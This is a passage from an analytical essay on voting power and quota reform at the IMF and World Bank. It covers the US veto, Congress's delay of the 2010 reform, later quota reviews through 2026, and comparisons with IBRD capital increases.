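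The random-voting assumption is less suitable for measuring the American veto. Under it, the few coalitions that reach 85 percent barely do so, and nearly all of them would fail without Japan, so the index gives Japan and the United States the same power. But a reform supported by every member except Japan passes with 93.9 percent of the votes, while one supported by every member except the United States fails with 83.5 percent.

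The choice of index also affects the result. The Shapley-Shubik index is based on members joining a coalition one by one in random order, and it measures how often each member's votes take the coalition over the threshold. In Kurz's figures for 2015, Germany had 5.8 percent of the votes, but at the 85 percent threshold it had 2.9 percent of the power by the Banzhaf index and 6.0 percent by Shapley-Shubik. Petróczy prefers Banzhaf because studies of company shareholders suggest that Shapley-Shubik underestimates the largest holder's power. A third measure, the Felsenthal index, counts only winning coalitions with the fewest possible members. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) applies it to 188 IMF members and finds that only 77 have any power and that six of them hold 66 percent of it.

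None of these versions accounts for alliances or shared interests. Petróczy describes a model by Aleskerov and colleagues that adjusts for members' willingness to form coalitions. In that model, the group of countries represented by the Netherlands has more power on the Executive Board than the United States at the 85 percent threshold. Such rankings depend heavily on how a model represents preferences and are a poor guide to who could stop a particular reform.

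Petróczy proposes a threshold of 58 or 59 percent, which would bring members' power closest to their share of the votes. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.9 percent of the power. She argues that thresholds are generally easier to change than weights. This is doubtful for the IMF's most important decisions, because the Articles set the threshold for changing quotas, and amending the Articles takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States could block the change. A body that weighted votes by compute would have the same problem if its founders set a high threshold and required the same threshold to change it.

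### Do votes matter when the board decides by consensus?

One objection to focusing on voting power is that executive directors rarely take a formal vote. Research on IMF lending partly supports this objection, because it suggests that the United States influences loans even though it cannot veto them.

Thacker, in *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999), studied 87 developing countries between 1985 and 1994. After controlling for economic conditions, he found that countries whose votes in the UN General Assembly had moved closer to those of the United States were more likely to receive an IMF loan. This correlation may not be causal, because a government that turns to the West for other reasons may also become more willing to accept an IMF programme.

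Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland tried to get round that problem in *Global Horse Trading* (2009) by studying temporary seats on the UN Security Council, which rotate largely for reasons unrelated to a country's finances. Economic need is therefore a less likely explanation for extra lending to the countries that hold them. In data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, a country was more likely to take part in an IMF programme while it held a seat. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), the same authors examined up to 314 loan arrangements from 1992 to 2008 and found about 30 percent fewer conditions in those for Council members.

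The Security Council results are the stronger evidence that politics affects lending, but they don't isolate American influence. France and the United Kingdom, for example, also have an interest in the Council's votes. The studies also don't show how the influence works. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone argues that much of it is informal: other members let the United States override normal procedures when its vital interests are at stake, and in return it accepts less formal power than it could demand. If he is right, voting shares understate American influence over lending.

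Leech replies that consensus depends on the votes, because directors bargain with vote shares in mind. He compares the directors with large shareholders, who influence a company's managers even though they seldom need to vote against them. Japan campaigned for years for a larger share, which would have made little sense if votes did not matter. Still, American influence has limits when other large members object. After the invasion of Iraq, the United States proposed using IMF funds for the country's reconstruction, but Leech and Leech report that its allies gave the idea little support and it was dropped.

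Both arguments could be true of lending. Loans need only a simple majority, so the United States cannot veto them and its influence depends on support from other members, whether they give it because of the votes or for other reasons. Changes to quotas and to the Articles leave much less room for informal agreement. Directors can approve a loan without counting votes, but an amendment takes effect only when members with 85 percent of the votes have formally accepted it, and a member that does not reply counts against it.

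## The 2010 reform and the wait for Congress

On 15 December 2010, the IMF's governors finished voting on a plan to double the institution's quotas, move votes towards fast-growing economies and change how members choose the Executive Board. The IMF (2010) announced the next day that governors with 95.32 percent of the votes had supported the plan, above the 85 percent required. It took effect five years and six weeks after the vote. Towards the end of that time, nearly all the other members had approved it, and only a law from the US Congress was missing.

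### What the members agreed

The plan came out of the 14th general review of quotas. In April 2009, during the global financial crisis, the committee of ministers that advises the governors asked the Executive Board to finish the review two years early, by January 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service, members wanted to fix two problems. Quotas had seen no major increase since 1998 and had fallen behind the growth of world output, trade and capital flows. The votes of emerging economies also had not kept up with their weight in the world economy.

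The reform would double total quotas from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion, or about $756 billion at the time, according to the IMF (2010). The largest previous increase, in 1958–59, was 60.7 percent. Much of the increase would replace money that members had already committed through credit lines under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), which they would cut as their quotas grew.

The plan also changed how members choose the Executive Board. The five members with the largest quotas (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) each appointed a director, while the other members elected theirs. Under the Board Reform Amendment, a change to the IMF's Articles of Agreement, members would elect every director. This could make it easier for European states to share seats later, but it made no practical difference to the United States, which has enough votes to elect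 a director by itself.

Members also promised to keep the board at 24 directors and to reduce the number from advanced European economies by two. Those economies had eight directors in September 2012. Keeping 24 seats depends on continued agreement, because the amendment, printed in the IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas and Reform of the Executive Board* (2010), sets the number at 20. Any other number requires 85 percent of the votes at each election, every two years, so the United States can veto a larger board.

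The table shows shares before and after the reform, from the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010). The "before" figures include a smaller reform that members agreed to in 2008. The changes are calculated from unrounded shares.

| Member | Quota share before (%) | Quota share after (%) | Change (points) | Voting share before (%) | Voting share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
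| China | 4.00 | 6.39 | +2.40 | 3.81 | 6.07 |
| Brazil | 1.78 | 2.32 | +0.53 | 1.71 | 2.22 |
| India | 2.44 | 2.75 | +0.31 | 2.34 | 2.63 |
| Russia | 2.49 | 2.71 | +0.21 | 2.39 | 2.59 |
| United States | 17.67 | 17.41 | −0.26 | 16.73 | 16.48 |
| France | 4.51 | 4.23 | −0.28 | 4.29 | 4.02 |
| United Kingdom | 4.51 | 4.23 | −0.28 | 4.29 | 4.02 |
| Venezuela | 1.12 | 0.78 | −0.33 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Netherlands | 2.17 | 1.83 | −0.33 | 2.08 | 1.76 |
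| Canada | 2.67 | 2.31 | −0.36 | 2.55 | 2.21 |
| Germany | 6.11 | 5.59 | −0.52 | 5.80 | 5.31 |
| Belgium | 1.93 | 1.34 | −0.59 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93 | 2.10 | −0.83 | 2.80 | 2.01 |

According to the IMF's *Questions and Answers*, Brazil and India joined China and Russia among the ten largest shareholders, while Canada and Saudi Arabia dropped out.

The IMF presented the result as a shift of more than 6 percentage points of quota share to "dynamic" emerging and developing economies. That figure counts the gains but does not subtract what other developing countries, mainly oil exporters, lost. Emerging and developing economies as a group gained only 2.8 points. China gained 2.4 points. South Korea and Singapore, which the IMF's table counts with developing Asia, together gained another 0.6. The rest of the group lost about 0.2 points. Africa's share fell from 4.9 to 4.4 percent,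 although the poorest members together kept their 3.2 percent.

### Why the package needed Congress

The quota increases the governors approved could take effect only after three conditions were met. Members with at least 70 percent of all quotas had to consent to their own increases. The Board Reform Amendment had to enter into force, which required the usual acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes. An earlier amendment, part of the 2008 reform, also had to enter into force, and it did so in March 2011.

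Members other than the United States held more than 82 percent of quotas, so they could have met the 70 percent condition without it. But they held only about 83 percent of the votes, slightly less than the amendment required. Because the quota increase depended on the amendment, Congress could block the increase by withholding approval of an amendment that hardly affected the United States.

Congress has this role under the 1945 law by which the United States joined the IMF. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, forbids the President and every government agency to consent to a change in the US quota, or to accept an amendment to the Articles, "unless Congress by law authorizes such action". The section also bars the US governor of the World Bank from voting, without authorisation, for a capital increase that would raise the US subscription, but it does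 not bar a vote for a quota increase at the IMF. The administration could therefore vote for the 2010 resolution before Congress approved anything, and it must have done so, because the other members together held less than 95.32 percent of the votes.

The resolution does not explain why the members tied the quota increase to the amendment. One effect was to protect the United States. Suppose every other member had taken up its increase while Congress was still debating the American one. The US quota would have stayed at SDR 42.1 billion instead of rising by SDR 40.9 billion, and the US quota share would have been

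$$\frac{42.1}{476.8 - 40.9} \approx 9.7\%$$

With basic votes included, the US voting share would have dropped to about 9.2 percent, far below the 15 percent that a veto requires. This could not happen because the quota increases were tied to the amendment, and no quota could rise until the United States had accepted it. Congress could therefore delay indefinitely without the country losing any votes.

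A compute regime could reverse that incentive by letting new voting shares take effect for members that had ratified them, so that a country with a slow legislature would lose influence. A founding member with a veto would have good reason to refuse such a rule.

### The objections in Washington

The reform did not increase the total US commitment to the IMF. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) calculates that the United States would move $56.7 billion from the NAB to its quota. The quota would rise from $58.5 billion to $115.2 billion, while the NAB commitment would fall from $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion.

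The transfer could still count as spending in the US budget. From 1980 until 2009, Congress treated money for the IMF as an exchange of assets, because the United States received a claim on the IMF in return. In 2009 it began to treat new commitments as lines of credit and had to set money aside against possible losses. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, put that reserve at $5 billion for about $108 billion of new commitments. At the same rate, $56.7 billion would have needed a reserve of about $2.6 billion, minus any reserve released by the cut in the NAB. The cost therefore depended on whether the budget office judged quota money riskier than NAB money.

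The United States had more control over lending from the NAB than over lending from quotas. The IMF can draw on the NAB only after members with 85 percent of the commitments agree to activate it, for up to six months at a time. The United States had about a fifth of the commitments, so it could veto activation. Once money is in the quotas, a simple majority of the Executive Board can lend it. The reform would move $56.7 billion into the quotas from a fund whose activation the United States could veto, which is the strongest version of the argument about risk to taxpayers. Supporters of the reform could answer that the United States had never lost money on its quota and earned a little interest on it.

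Many of the doubts about taxpayer risk concerned Europe. In 2010 the IMF changed its rules to allow a very large loan to Greece. Under the old rules, a country could borrow on that scale only if its debt looked sustainable. The new "systemic exemption" let the IMF lend despite doubts about the debt if refusing might spread the crisis to other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal would probably not have met the old standard. Some opponents in the United States argued that Europe was rich enough to rescue its own members and that the IMF should stick to advice and monitoring.

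In 2011 and 2012, members of both houses introduced bills to cancel the commitments that Congress had approved in 2009, most of which were to the NAB. Passing these bills would have weakened another argument against the reform, that the IMF didn't need larger quotas because the NAB already gave it enough money.

Critics also doubted that emerging economies supported free markets and the existing norms of the international financial institutions, and feared that giving them more influence would pull IMF policy away from American preferences. But the reform shifted the balance only modestly. The advanced economies' voting share fell from 57.9 to 55.3 percent, still enough to carry any simple-majority decision if they agreed. Supporters of the reform warned that emerging economies might set up rival institutions if they had too little influence in the IMF.

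### Failed attempts, 2011 to 2014

Other members besides the United States were also slow at first. In the resolution, members had committed to use their "best efforts" to complete the necessary steps by the annual meetings in the autumn of 2012. According to a 2012 IMF status report, members with roughly 57 percent of all votes had accepted the Board Reform Amendment, only about two-thirds of the 85 percent required. The US vote would have raised the total to about 74 percent, which was still too low. Thirty-five members had consented to their quota increases but had not yet accepted the amendment.

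The members missed the 2012 target, and press reports described tension over American inaction at the annual meetings that October. Part of the irritation arose because successive US administrations had supported more votes for emerging economies, and the Obama administration had helped shape the 2010 agreement. Douglas Rediker, a former US official on the IMF's board, wrote that the United States had wanted goodwill for taking the lead in correcting an unfair structure.

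The Obama administration was also slow to make a formal request to Congress. For several years it tried to persuade legislators to introduce a funding bill, but it first included the reform in its budget request for fiscal year 2014, which began in October 2013. It repeated the request in the next two budgets.

In the spring of 2014, supporters in the Senate added the IMF provisions to a bill on aid to Ukraine. The reform would have raised Ukraine's quota from about SDR 1.4 billion to SDR 2.0 billion, which could have let the country borrow more from the IMF. But the provisions were removed before the bill passed. In December, the spending bill for fiscal year 2015 also contained nothing for the IMF.

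Meanwhile, the other members had largely finished. The Congressional Research Service gives the position in early 2015:

| Measure | Requirement | Approvals | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board Reform Amendment | 113 members with 85% of votes | 146 members | 77.07% of votes |
| Quota increases | Members with 70% of quotas | 163 members | 80.17% of quotas |

The American vote, then 16.75 percent, would have brought acceptances of the amendment to almost 94 percent. Members had already met the separate condition for the quota increases by a wide margin, but the increases could not take effect until the amendment did. The Executive Board had to keep extending the deadline for consent, originally 31 December 2011. An IMF paper (2014) on a further extension also covered consents outstanding from the 2008 reform and the 11th general review.

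### Proposals to get round Congress

The IMF began looking for alternatives in early 2014. The Executive Board proposed that the chairman of the ministers' committee consult members on the "available options" for completing the reform, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 14/22* (2014). In October, members agreed to consider other steps if the United States had not acted by the end of the year. After Congress left the IMF out of the December spending bill, Managing Director Christine Lagarde asked the staff for options that needed neither authorisation nor money from Congress.

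The Executive Board then proposed that the governors aim to agree on interim steps by 30 June 2015. It insisted that these steps "should not in any way be seen as a substitute" for the 2010 reform (IMF, *Press Release No. 15/20*, 2015). Members discussed two main options.

One option was to separate the quota increase from the Board Reform Amendment. Members with over 80 percent of quotas had already consented, so the increases could then have taken effect for everyone except the United States. This would have cut the US voting share to around 9 percent, as calculated above. But removing a condition from a quota increase would probably have required a new decision by 85 percent of the votes, so the administration could have blocked it. The Congressional Research Service thought it extremely unlikely that any administration would let the increase proceed without American participation.

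Congress could have divided the package itself, but this would not have helped. If it had authorised only the amendment, the other members' quotas would have risen and the United States would have lost its veto. Nothing would have taken effect if it had authorised only the quota increase, because the amendment would still have been short of votes.

The second option was an ad hoc quota increase for a few under-represented members. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2015 that most experts expected this to be the interim solution. The administration could have voted for it without going to Congress, because US law requires authorisation for a change in the American quota but not for changes in other countries' quotas. The 2008 reform, which included ad hoc increases for 54 members, provided a precedent.

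However, an ad hoc increase could not have delivered much of the 2010 reform without ending the US veto. With the US quota unchanged at SDR 42.1 billion, the US voting share would fall to 15 percent once total quotas reached about SDR 266 billion, which left room for other members to add about SDR 27 billion. The 2010 plan would have raised China's quota by about SDR 21 billion and India's by a little over SDR 7 billion. Those two increases alone would have brought the US voting share to just under 15 percent. Smaller increases were possible, but they would have left most of the promised shift undone and added little to the IMF's resources.

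The members adopted neither option. The arithmetic is enough to explain why separation failed. It is less clear why ad hoc increases failed, since a modest version would have preserved the American veto. Some members may have feared that a partial deal would take the pressure off Congress, which would fit the Executive Board's insistence that interim steps were no substitute for the full reform.

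Without changing the Articles or quotas, IMF members found substitutes for parts of the package. In November 2012, Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats on the Executive Board, and Austria took Belgium's former place, reportedly on the understanding that it would rotate with Turkey, the Czech Republic and Hungary. For funding, the IMF relied on the NAB and on bilateral credit lines from about 32 countries, not including the United States. By 2015, quotas made up only about a quarter of the roughly $1.2 trillion available to the IMF. The IMF could therefore work around the delay in funding much more easily than the delay in changing voting shares.

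### The December 2015 deal

Congress approved the reform on 18 December 2015 as part of the spending bill for fiscal year 2016. The law, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, allowed the US governor to accept the Board Reform Amendment. *22 U.S.C. § 286xx* authorised consent to a quota increase of SDR 40,871,800,000, provided that Congress had appropriated the money. The bill appropriated it and cancelled an equal amount of the American commitment to the NAB.

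Congress attached conditions, which the Congressional Research Service described the day before the bill became law. The Treasury had to certify that it had taken "all necessary steps" to seek an end to the systemic exemption before it could transfer the money. The US executive director had to consult Congress before approving very large loans, and the Treasury had to supply an analysis of the borrower's debt. The remaining American contribution to the NAB would expire in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it. The bill also required reports on the IMF's work and on American participation in it, and a study of how the budget should treat future contributions.

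These conditions gave the opponents much of what they had asked for on Greece and on oversight, but probably did little harm to the other members. IMF staff already favoured ending the systemic exemption. The Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) judged the conditions manageable and noted that the Treasury had room to negotiate over the exemption's replacement. The Center, a Washington research group that supported the reform, thought that five years of congressional "indifference" had damaged American leadership far more than the conditions would. "Indifference" may understate the opposition, since some legislators had specific objections and held out until the law addressed them.

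Fear of losing the veto does not explain why Congress waited. The reform lowered the US voting share by only a quarter of a percentage point, to 16.48 percent, and none of the conditions concerned voting shares. Several countries that gave up more had consented long before. Once members with 80.17 percent of quotas had consented, the holdouts other than the United States together held at most about 3 percent. Germany, France and the United Kingdom each held more than that, so all three must have already consented to a smaller share.

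The US veto helped prolong the delay, because the quickest ways around Congress would have ended that veto, and no administration was likely to agree to them. Since Congress could block a change in other countries' votes, it could obtain concessions on loans to Greece and on its own oversight of the Treasury.

The Board Reform Amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, less than six weeks after Congress acted, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016). Members could then pay for their quota increases, which took effect over the following weeks. By then the delay had also held up the next quota review. The 2010 resolution had asked the Executive Board to complete the 15th general review by January 2014, and the members had twice moved that date back. The IMF later recorded that on 15 December 2015, three days before the new law, the board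 told the governors it would miss the latest deadline because the 2010 reform was not yet in force.

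## Later share reviews at the IMF and the World Bank

The IMF has concluded two general reviews of quotas since it agreed the 2010 reform, and neither has changed the distribution of quota shares. The 15th review closed in February 2020 without an increase. The 16th, which the governors concluded on 15 December 2023, would raise every quota by 50 percent. It cannot take effect without US consent, and Congress had not approved it almost three years later. World Bank members agreed to shift shares in 2010 and 2018, and both changes went ahead.

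### The 15th review: more money, the same votes

During the 15th review, the US Treasury thought the IMF already had enough money. A quota change needs 85 percent of the votes, so US opposition ruled out an increase. The members instead doubled the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), and the larger credit lines took effect in January 2021.

Congress authorised the American part of the NAB increase in March 2020, about seven weeks after the review closed, whereas it had taken five years to approve the 2010 quota reform. The pandemic explains much of the speed, since the authorisation was part of an emergency relief law. But the NAB also suited American preferences better than quotas, because the United States can veto its activation.

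### The 16th review: an increase in proportion

By October 2023 the members were negotiating an equiproportional quota increase of between 35 and 50 percent. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, said it was "pretty likely to get done", the Bretton Woods Project (2023) reported. The United States had made any shift in shares conditional on China respecting the IMF's "roles and norms" and helping to strengthen the international monetary system. Many other members would have supported a realignment alongside the increase, according to an IMF account relayed by the Philippine news site Context.ph. A realignment could not pass against American opposition, so the members agreed to the increase and postponed the question of shares. They asked the Executive Board to develop options by June 2025, including a new quota formula, for use in the 17th review.

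The 50 percent increase would add nearly SDR 240 billion to total quotas but leave the IMF's lending capacity about where it is, because the NAB will shrink and the IMF's bilateral loans from members will end once the new quotas are in force. More of that capacity would be permanent, since quotas don't expire as credit lines do.

That autumn the ministers' committee also called for a 25th seat on the Executive Board, and a third director for sub-Saharan Africa took it in November 2024. This change went through quickly and needed no legislature's approval, but it did not shift any votes between countries, because a director casts only the votes of the countries in his or her group.

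### Why the other members cannot reach 85 percent

No member's quota increase under the 16th review can take effect until members with 85 percent of total quotas have consented to their own increases. By 29 October 2025, 132 members had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The American share used below is the 17.43 percent that the United States held when the governors voted.

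| Group | Share of total quotas (%) |
|---|---|
| 132 members that had consented | 72.78 |
| United States | 17.43 |
| 58 other members yet to consent | 9.79 |
| Everyone except the United States | 82.57 |
| The 132 members plus the United States | 90.21 |

The 58 other members that had not consented held less than the missing 12.22 points between them, and three of them (Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela) could not consent at all at that stage. American consent would have been enough without any of them. A parallel condition on the NAB also depended on American consent. Lenders with 90 percent of the NAB's credit lines had to agree to the planned cut, and those that had agreed held 83.90 percent. Only two lenders had not agreed, and the United States held nearly all of the remaining 16.10 percent.

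In the 2010 reform, the threshold for consents was only 70 percent, and the linked amendment protected the American veto. The 16th review contains no amendment, and the higher consent threshold gives the same protection directly. Had the members kept 70 percent, the increase would have been in force by October 2025 for the countries that had consented. With their quotas up by half and the American quota unchanged, the US quota share would have been

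$$\frac{17.43}{100 + 0.5 \times 72.78} \approx 12.8\%$$

and its voting share about 12.1 percent, well short of a veto. Congress would then have had a strong reason to act. Under the 85 percent rule it can wait at no cost in votes.

China, India, Brazil, Russia and South Africa had all consented, although the increase gave none of them a larger share. Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom had also consented, but Italy, Mexico and Argentina were among the members that had not. Fear of losing influence explains this delay less well than the delay over the 2010 reform, because an equiproportional increase leaves every member's share unchanged. The consent requirement is enough to stop even a reform that does not redistribute votes.

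The Executive Board has responded by extending the deadline by six months at a time. After the first extension, it granted others in May 2025, November 2025 and May 2026. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records the May 2026 extension.

| Date of decision | Deadline for consent |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2023 (governors' resolution) | 15 November 2024 |
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
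| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

An extension needs only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States cannot use its veto to make the offer lapse. IMF staff submitted the November 2025 extension under a procedure that lets a proposal pass without a meeting if no director objects. Each extension also keeps the 14th review open, because two members had still not consented to the increases agreed in 2010.

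*El FMI frente a una economía mundial que crece más rápido* (2026), from the Argentine outlet R24N, still treated the increase as pending eight days before the 15 November 2026 deadline. There is no public sign that the United States consented in time. A fifth extension would follow the board's practice, and letting the offer expire would discard the consents of more than 130 members.

The IMF can wait for the quota increase because other countries are lending it the money. By late October 2025, 36 creditors had extended bilateral loan agreements worth SDR 122.6 billion. Japan had the largest, followed by China and Germany, and the United States had none. Twenty-nine of the agreements run out at the end of 2027, even if the quota increase has not happened by then. Pressure on Congress may grow as that date approaches, although the creditors could agree to extend again, as they have before.

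### The request in Congress

The second Trump administration has asked Congress for the increase twice. It first did so in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*. (The committee is a Washington group that supports both institutions and is separate from the Bretton Woods Project, which criticises them.) Congress left the increase out of that year's appropriations act. The administration repeated the request in an appendix to its fiscal 2027 budget, David Lawder of Reuters reported in April 2026.

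In June 2026, French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, tried to attach the increase to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let the US governor consent to an increase of SDR 41,497,100,000, exactly half the present American quota. It came with conditions:

- The Treasury may now support new issues of SDRs without a new law as long as the American allocation does not exceed the whole US quota in each "basic period", normally five years. The amendment would cut this to half the quota in any eight years.
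- American representatives would have to oppose a greater weight for China's currency, the renminbi, in the basket that sets the value of the SDR, unless the Treasury reported that China had met tests on exchange rates and debt relief.
- They would also have to oppose exchanges of SDRs for the benefit of governments that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism.

As in 2015, the conditions for approval have little to do with voting shares. Even if the bill had passed with the amendment, American consent would not have been complete, because the authority would apply only once Congress had appropriated the money in a separate act.

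By Hill's figures, the amendment would end SDR 9.2 billion of American NAB authority and add SDR 41.5 billion of new quota, raising the total American commitment by about SDR 32 billion. Lawder describes the increase as largely a transfer of American funds from the NAB. That was true of the 2010 reform, but this time the transfer covers just over a fifth of the increase, because the new quotas mostly replace bilateral loans, which other countries made. Lawder also reports that the change needs no budgetary outlay. That can be correct even though the commitment rises, since Washington counts outlays and commitments differently. Still, a legislator who objected in 2015 to moving money out of the NAB would have more to object to now.

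Democrats clearly won the November 2026 congressional elections, according to *Sin fecha para el desembolso de u$s900 millones* by the Argentine broadcaster C5N. Anything the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will need a new bill in January 2027. Party control does not reliably predict what will happen then, since a Congress with Republican majorities in both houses approved the 2010 reform after a divided Congress had dropped it.

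### The Diriyah principles

The options for realignment that members had asked for by June 2025 did not arrive. In April 2025 the ministers' committee moved the date to spring 2026 and asked for less, a "set of principles to guide future discussions", as the Bretton Woods Project (2025) noted with some irritation. The Executive Board produced them in April 2026 and the committee endorsed them that month. There are eight Diriyah Guiding Principles, which in shortened form are:

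1. The IMF must remain strong, adequately funded and based on quotas.
2. Voice and representation bring responsibilities as well as rights.
3. Reforms should support the IMF's legitimacy, effectiveness and financial soundness, and its ability to reach consensus.
4. Reforms should be pragmatic, gradual and widely acceptable, and the IMF's own governing bodies should decide on them.
5. General reviews should consider both the IMF's resources and the distribution of quota shares. Changes in shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the poorest members and happen regularly, while "avoiding excessive change" for any member in a single review.
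6. Changes to the Executive Board and the ministers' committee should keep a regional balance and protect the poorest members, with the bodies of 2025 as the baseline.
7. Members should choose the Managing Director by an open, transparent procedure based on merit.
8. All members should carry out agreed reforms in a timely manner.

The commitment to timely action can only be aimed at the 16th review, and above all at the United States, which accepted it along with everyone else. The commitment has no deadline or penalty. In its statement that month, the IMF committee also called for the outstanding approvals "with no further delay".

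The limit on "excessive change" matters more for the long run. The IMF text applies it to both increases and decreases but gives no number. The 2010 reform is a rough guide, because nobody has since proposed a faster change that the members would accept. In that reform, China had the largest gain in quota share, 2.40 points, and Saudi Arabia had the largest loss, 0.83 points. If members took those figures as the ceiling, China would need four reviews to close its present gap of 8.21 points, and the United States would need four to give up its excess of 2.65 points. At one review every five years, that is about two decades. This assumes that the gap stops growing in the meantime and that every review makes the largest change allowed, neither of which has happened lately.

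A member that could lose a lot in a single review has good reason to block it, but may let the review through if it knows the limit will keep its loss small. However, small changes add up only if members keep agreeing to them, and the IMF has made none since 2010.

### The 17th review after Bangkok

The 17th review is due by December 2028. By the time members met in Bangkok in October 2026, they had not agreed on a new formula or the size of any increase. The ministers' committee issued a statement whose wording all members had accepted. Reuters' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* covered its passages on war, energy prices and debt, and reported no breakthrough on quotas. Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, pressed for firm dates and an immediate revision of the formula, according to Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*. Pogled.info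 is a Bulgarian opinion site and not a strong source, though the demand would fit China's interest.

The American position is clearer. In his statement for the meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he was working to get Congress to approve the 16th review and that any later realignment must come with a new formula (Newsroom America, *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). He accepts that shares should reflect members' relative positions in the world economy. But he also wants future reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and he says it has enough.

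Together, those two views could postpone a realignment indefinitely. Without new quotas to distribute, the IMF can raise China's share only by cutting another member's quota, which requires that member's consent. Bessent cites the Diriyah principles to support his position. They mention the adequacy of resources, but they also give the distribution of shares as a separate purpose of general reviews, so other members can cite the same sentence against him.

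Whether the IMF has enough money is open to dispute. R24N, drawing on the economist Michael Gavin, points out that the IMF's lending capacity has barely changed since 2012, while the world economy has grown by 56 percent in nominal terms. The resources available for lending have fallen from about 2.5 percent of all countries' external liabilities in 1980 to less than 1 percent. But the IMF is turning away few governments for lack of funds, and its staff wrote in October 2025 that it had adequate resources for the time being.

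The unfinished 16th review could itself become a reason for delay in 2028, as the unfinished 2010 reform was for the 15th.

### How the World Bank changes its shares

At the IBRD, the World Bank's main lending arm, the governors create new shares and decide how many each member may buy. In a general capital increase, members can buy shares in proportion to what they already hold, while a selective increase lets under-represented members buy more. Most of the price is "callable", meaning the member must pay it only if the Bank cannot meet its debts. Of the $86.2 billion in new capital that members agreed to in 2010, only $5.1 billion was cash.

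The World Bank completed what it called its voice reform in two phases. In the first, agreed in 2008, members doubled basic votes. In the second, agreed in April 2010, they used a selective capital increase to move another 3.13 percentage points of the votes to developing and transition countries, which brought that group to 47.19 percent. The group included some high-income economies, such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia, so the total overstates the influence of poorer countries.

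The World Bank's members devised a one-off formula to distribute the shares in 2010. Economic weight counted for 75 percent, contributions to the International Development Association (IDA) for 20 percent, and a measure of development contributions for the rest. IDA is the arm of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. The members also promised to review shareholdings every five years. In 2016 they agreed on a standing formula that gives 80 percent of the weight to GDP, measured as a blend of market rates and purchasing power, as at the IMF, and 20 percent to IDA contributions. The World Bank therefore gives members credit for voluntary contributions, which the IMF's members have so far refused to do. This favours rich donors, but it also lets a rising economy earn shares by contributing more.

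In April 2018 the members agreed on another capital increase, again partly selective, that included $7.5 billion in cash for the IBRD. The table shows how voting shares have changed. The middle column gives the shares that members agreed in 2010, which took effect only as each country bought its new stock.

| Member | IBRD voting share before the 2010 package (%) | Agreed in 2010 (%) | April 2026 (%) |
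|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.36 | 15.85 | 15.98 |
| Japan | 7.85 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Germany | 4.48 | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| China | 2.77 | 4.42 | 5.75 |
| India | 2.77 | 2.91 | 2.95 |
| Brazil | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| South Korea | 0.99 | 1.57 | 1.58 |

China accounts for most of the shift in votes. Japan's loss in 2010 was about twice that of the United States or Germany, and India and Brazil have hardly gained. The 2020 review led to no new shares, while members were still buying shares from the 2018 package. Another review was due in 2025, and campaigners wanted it to give African governments more votes. Voting shares in April 2026 are still close to what the 2018 package was meant to produce, so the 2025 review has not yet changed the balance.

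### Did the Bank adjust faster than the Fund?

Since 2010, China's voting share has risen more at the World Bank than at the IMF. Its share at the IBRD, the Bank's main lending arm, has more than doubled, rising by 2.98 points, while its share at the IMF has risen by 2.27 points, from 3.81 to 6.08 percent. The Bank made two realignments in that time and the Fund made one, which took effect more than three years after its target date. The Fund had started earlier, however, with an ad hoc increase in 2006. China had about 2.9 percent of the IMF's votes before that increase, and its gains at the two institutions are nearly equal if measured from then.

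The voting rules explain much of the difference, because the United States has no veto over an IBRD capital increase. The governors adopted the 2010 package in March 2011, nine months before Congress authorised American participation. They adopted the 2018 package in October 2018, and Congress authorised participation in December 2019. At the IMF, either package would have had to wait for Congress.

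Each IBRD member's new votes also count as soon as it buys its shares, whether or not other members have bought theirs. A country with a slow legislature therefore loses voting share while it waits, and the United States can lose only a little before it falls below the 15 percent it needs to veto amendments. A similar arrangement would have changed Congress's incentives in the 2010 IMF reform. Both IBRD authorisations still took Congress about 20 months from the original agreement, compared with five years for the IMF reform.

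Other reasons have nothing to do with voting rules. Callable capital costs a legislature far less cash than its face value suggests. The United States also wanted the Bank to charge its richer borrowers more and to restrain salary growth, and the Bank agreed to both in 2018. China was the most prominent of those borrowers. In his October 2026 statement, Bessent called the planned end of World Bank lending to China and Poland "an important milestone". The IMF has had fewer concessions like these to offer Congress.

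The Bank's rules also have a weakness, because a selective increase shifts voting shares only if the countries due to lose share choose not to use their right to keep it. Japan and the European members chose not to use that right in 2010 and 2018. If they had used it, the Bank would still have raised its capital, but China's share would have risen much less. Even though they held back, China has a smaller share of the votes at the Bank than at the Fund.

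## How emerging economies responded

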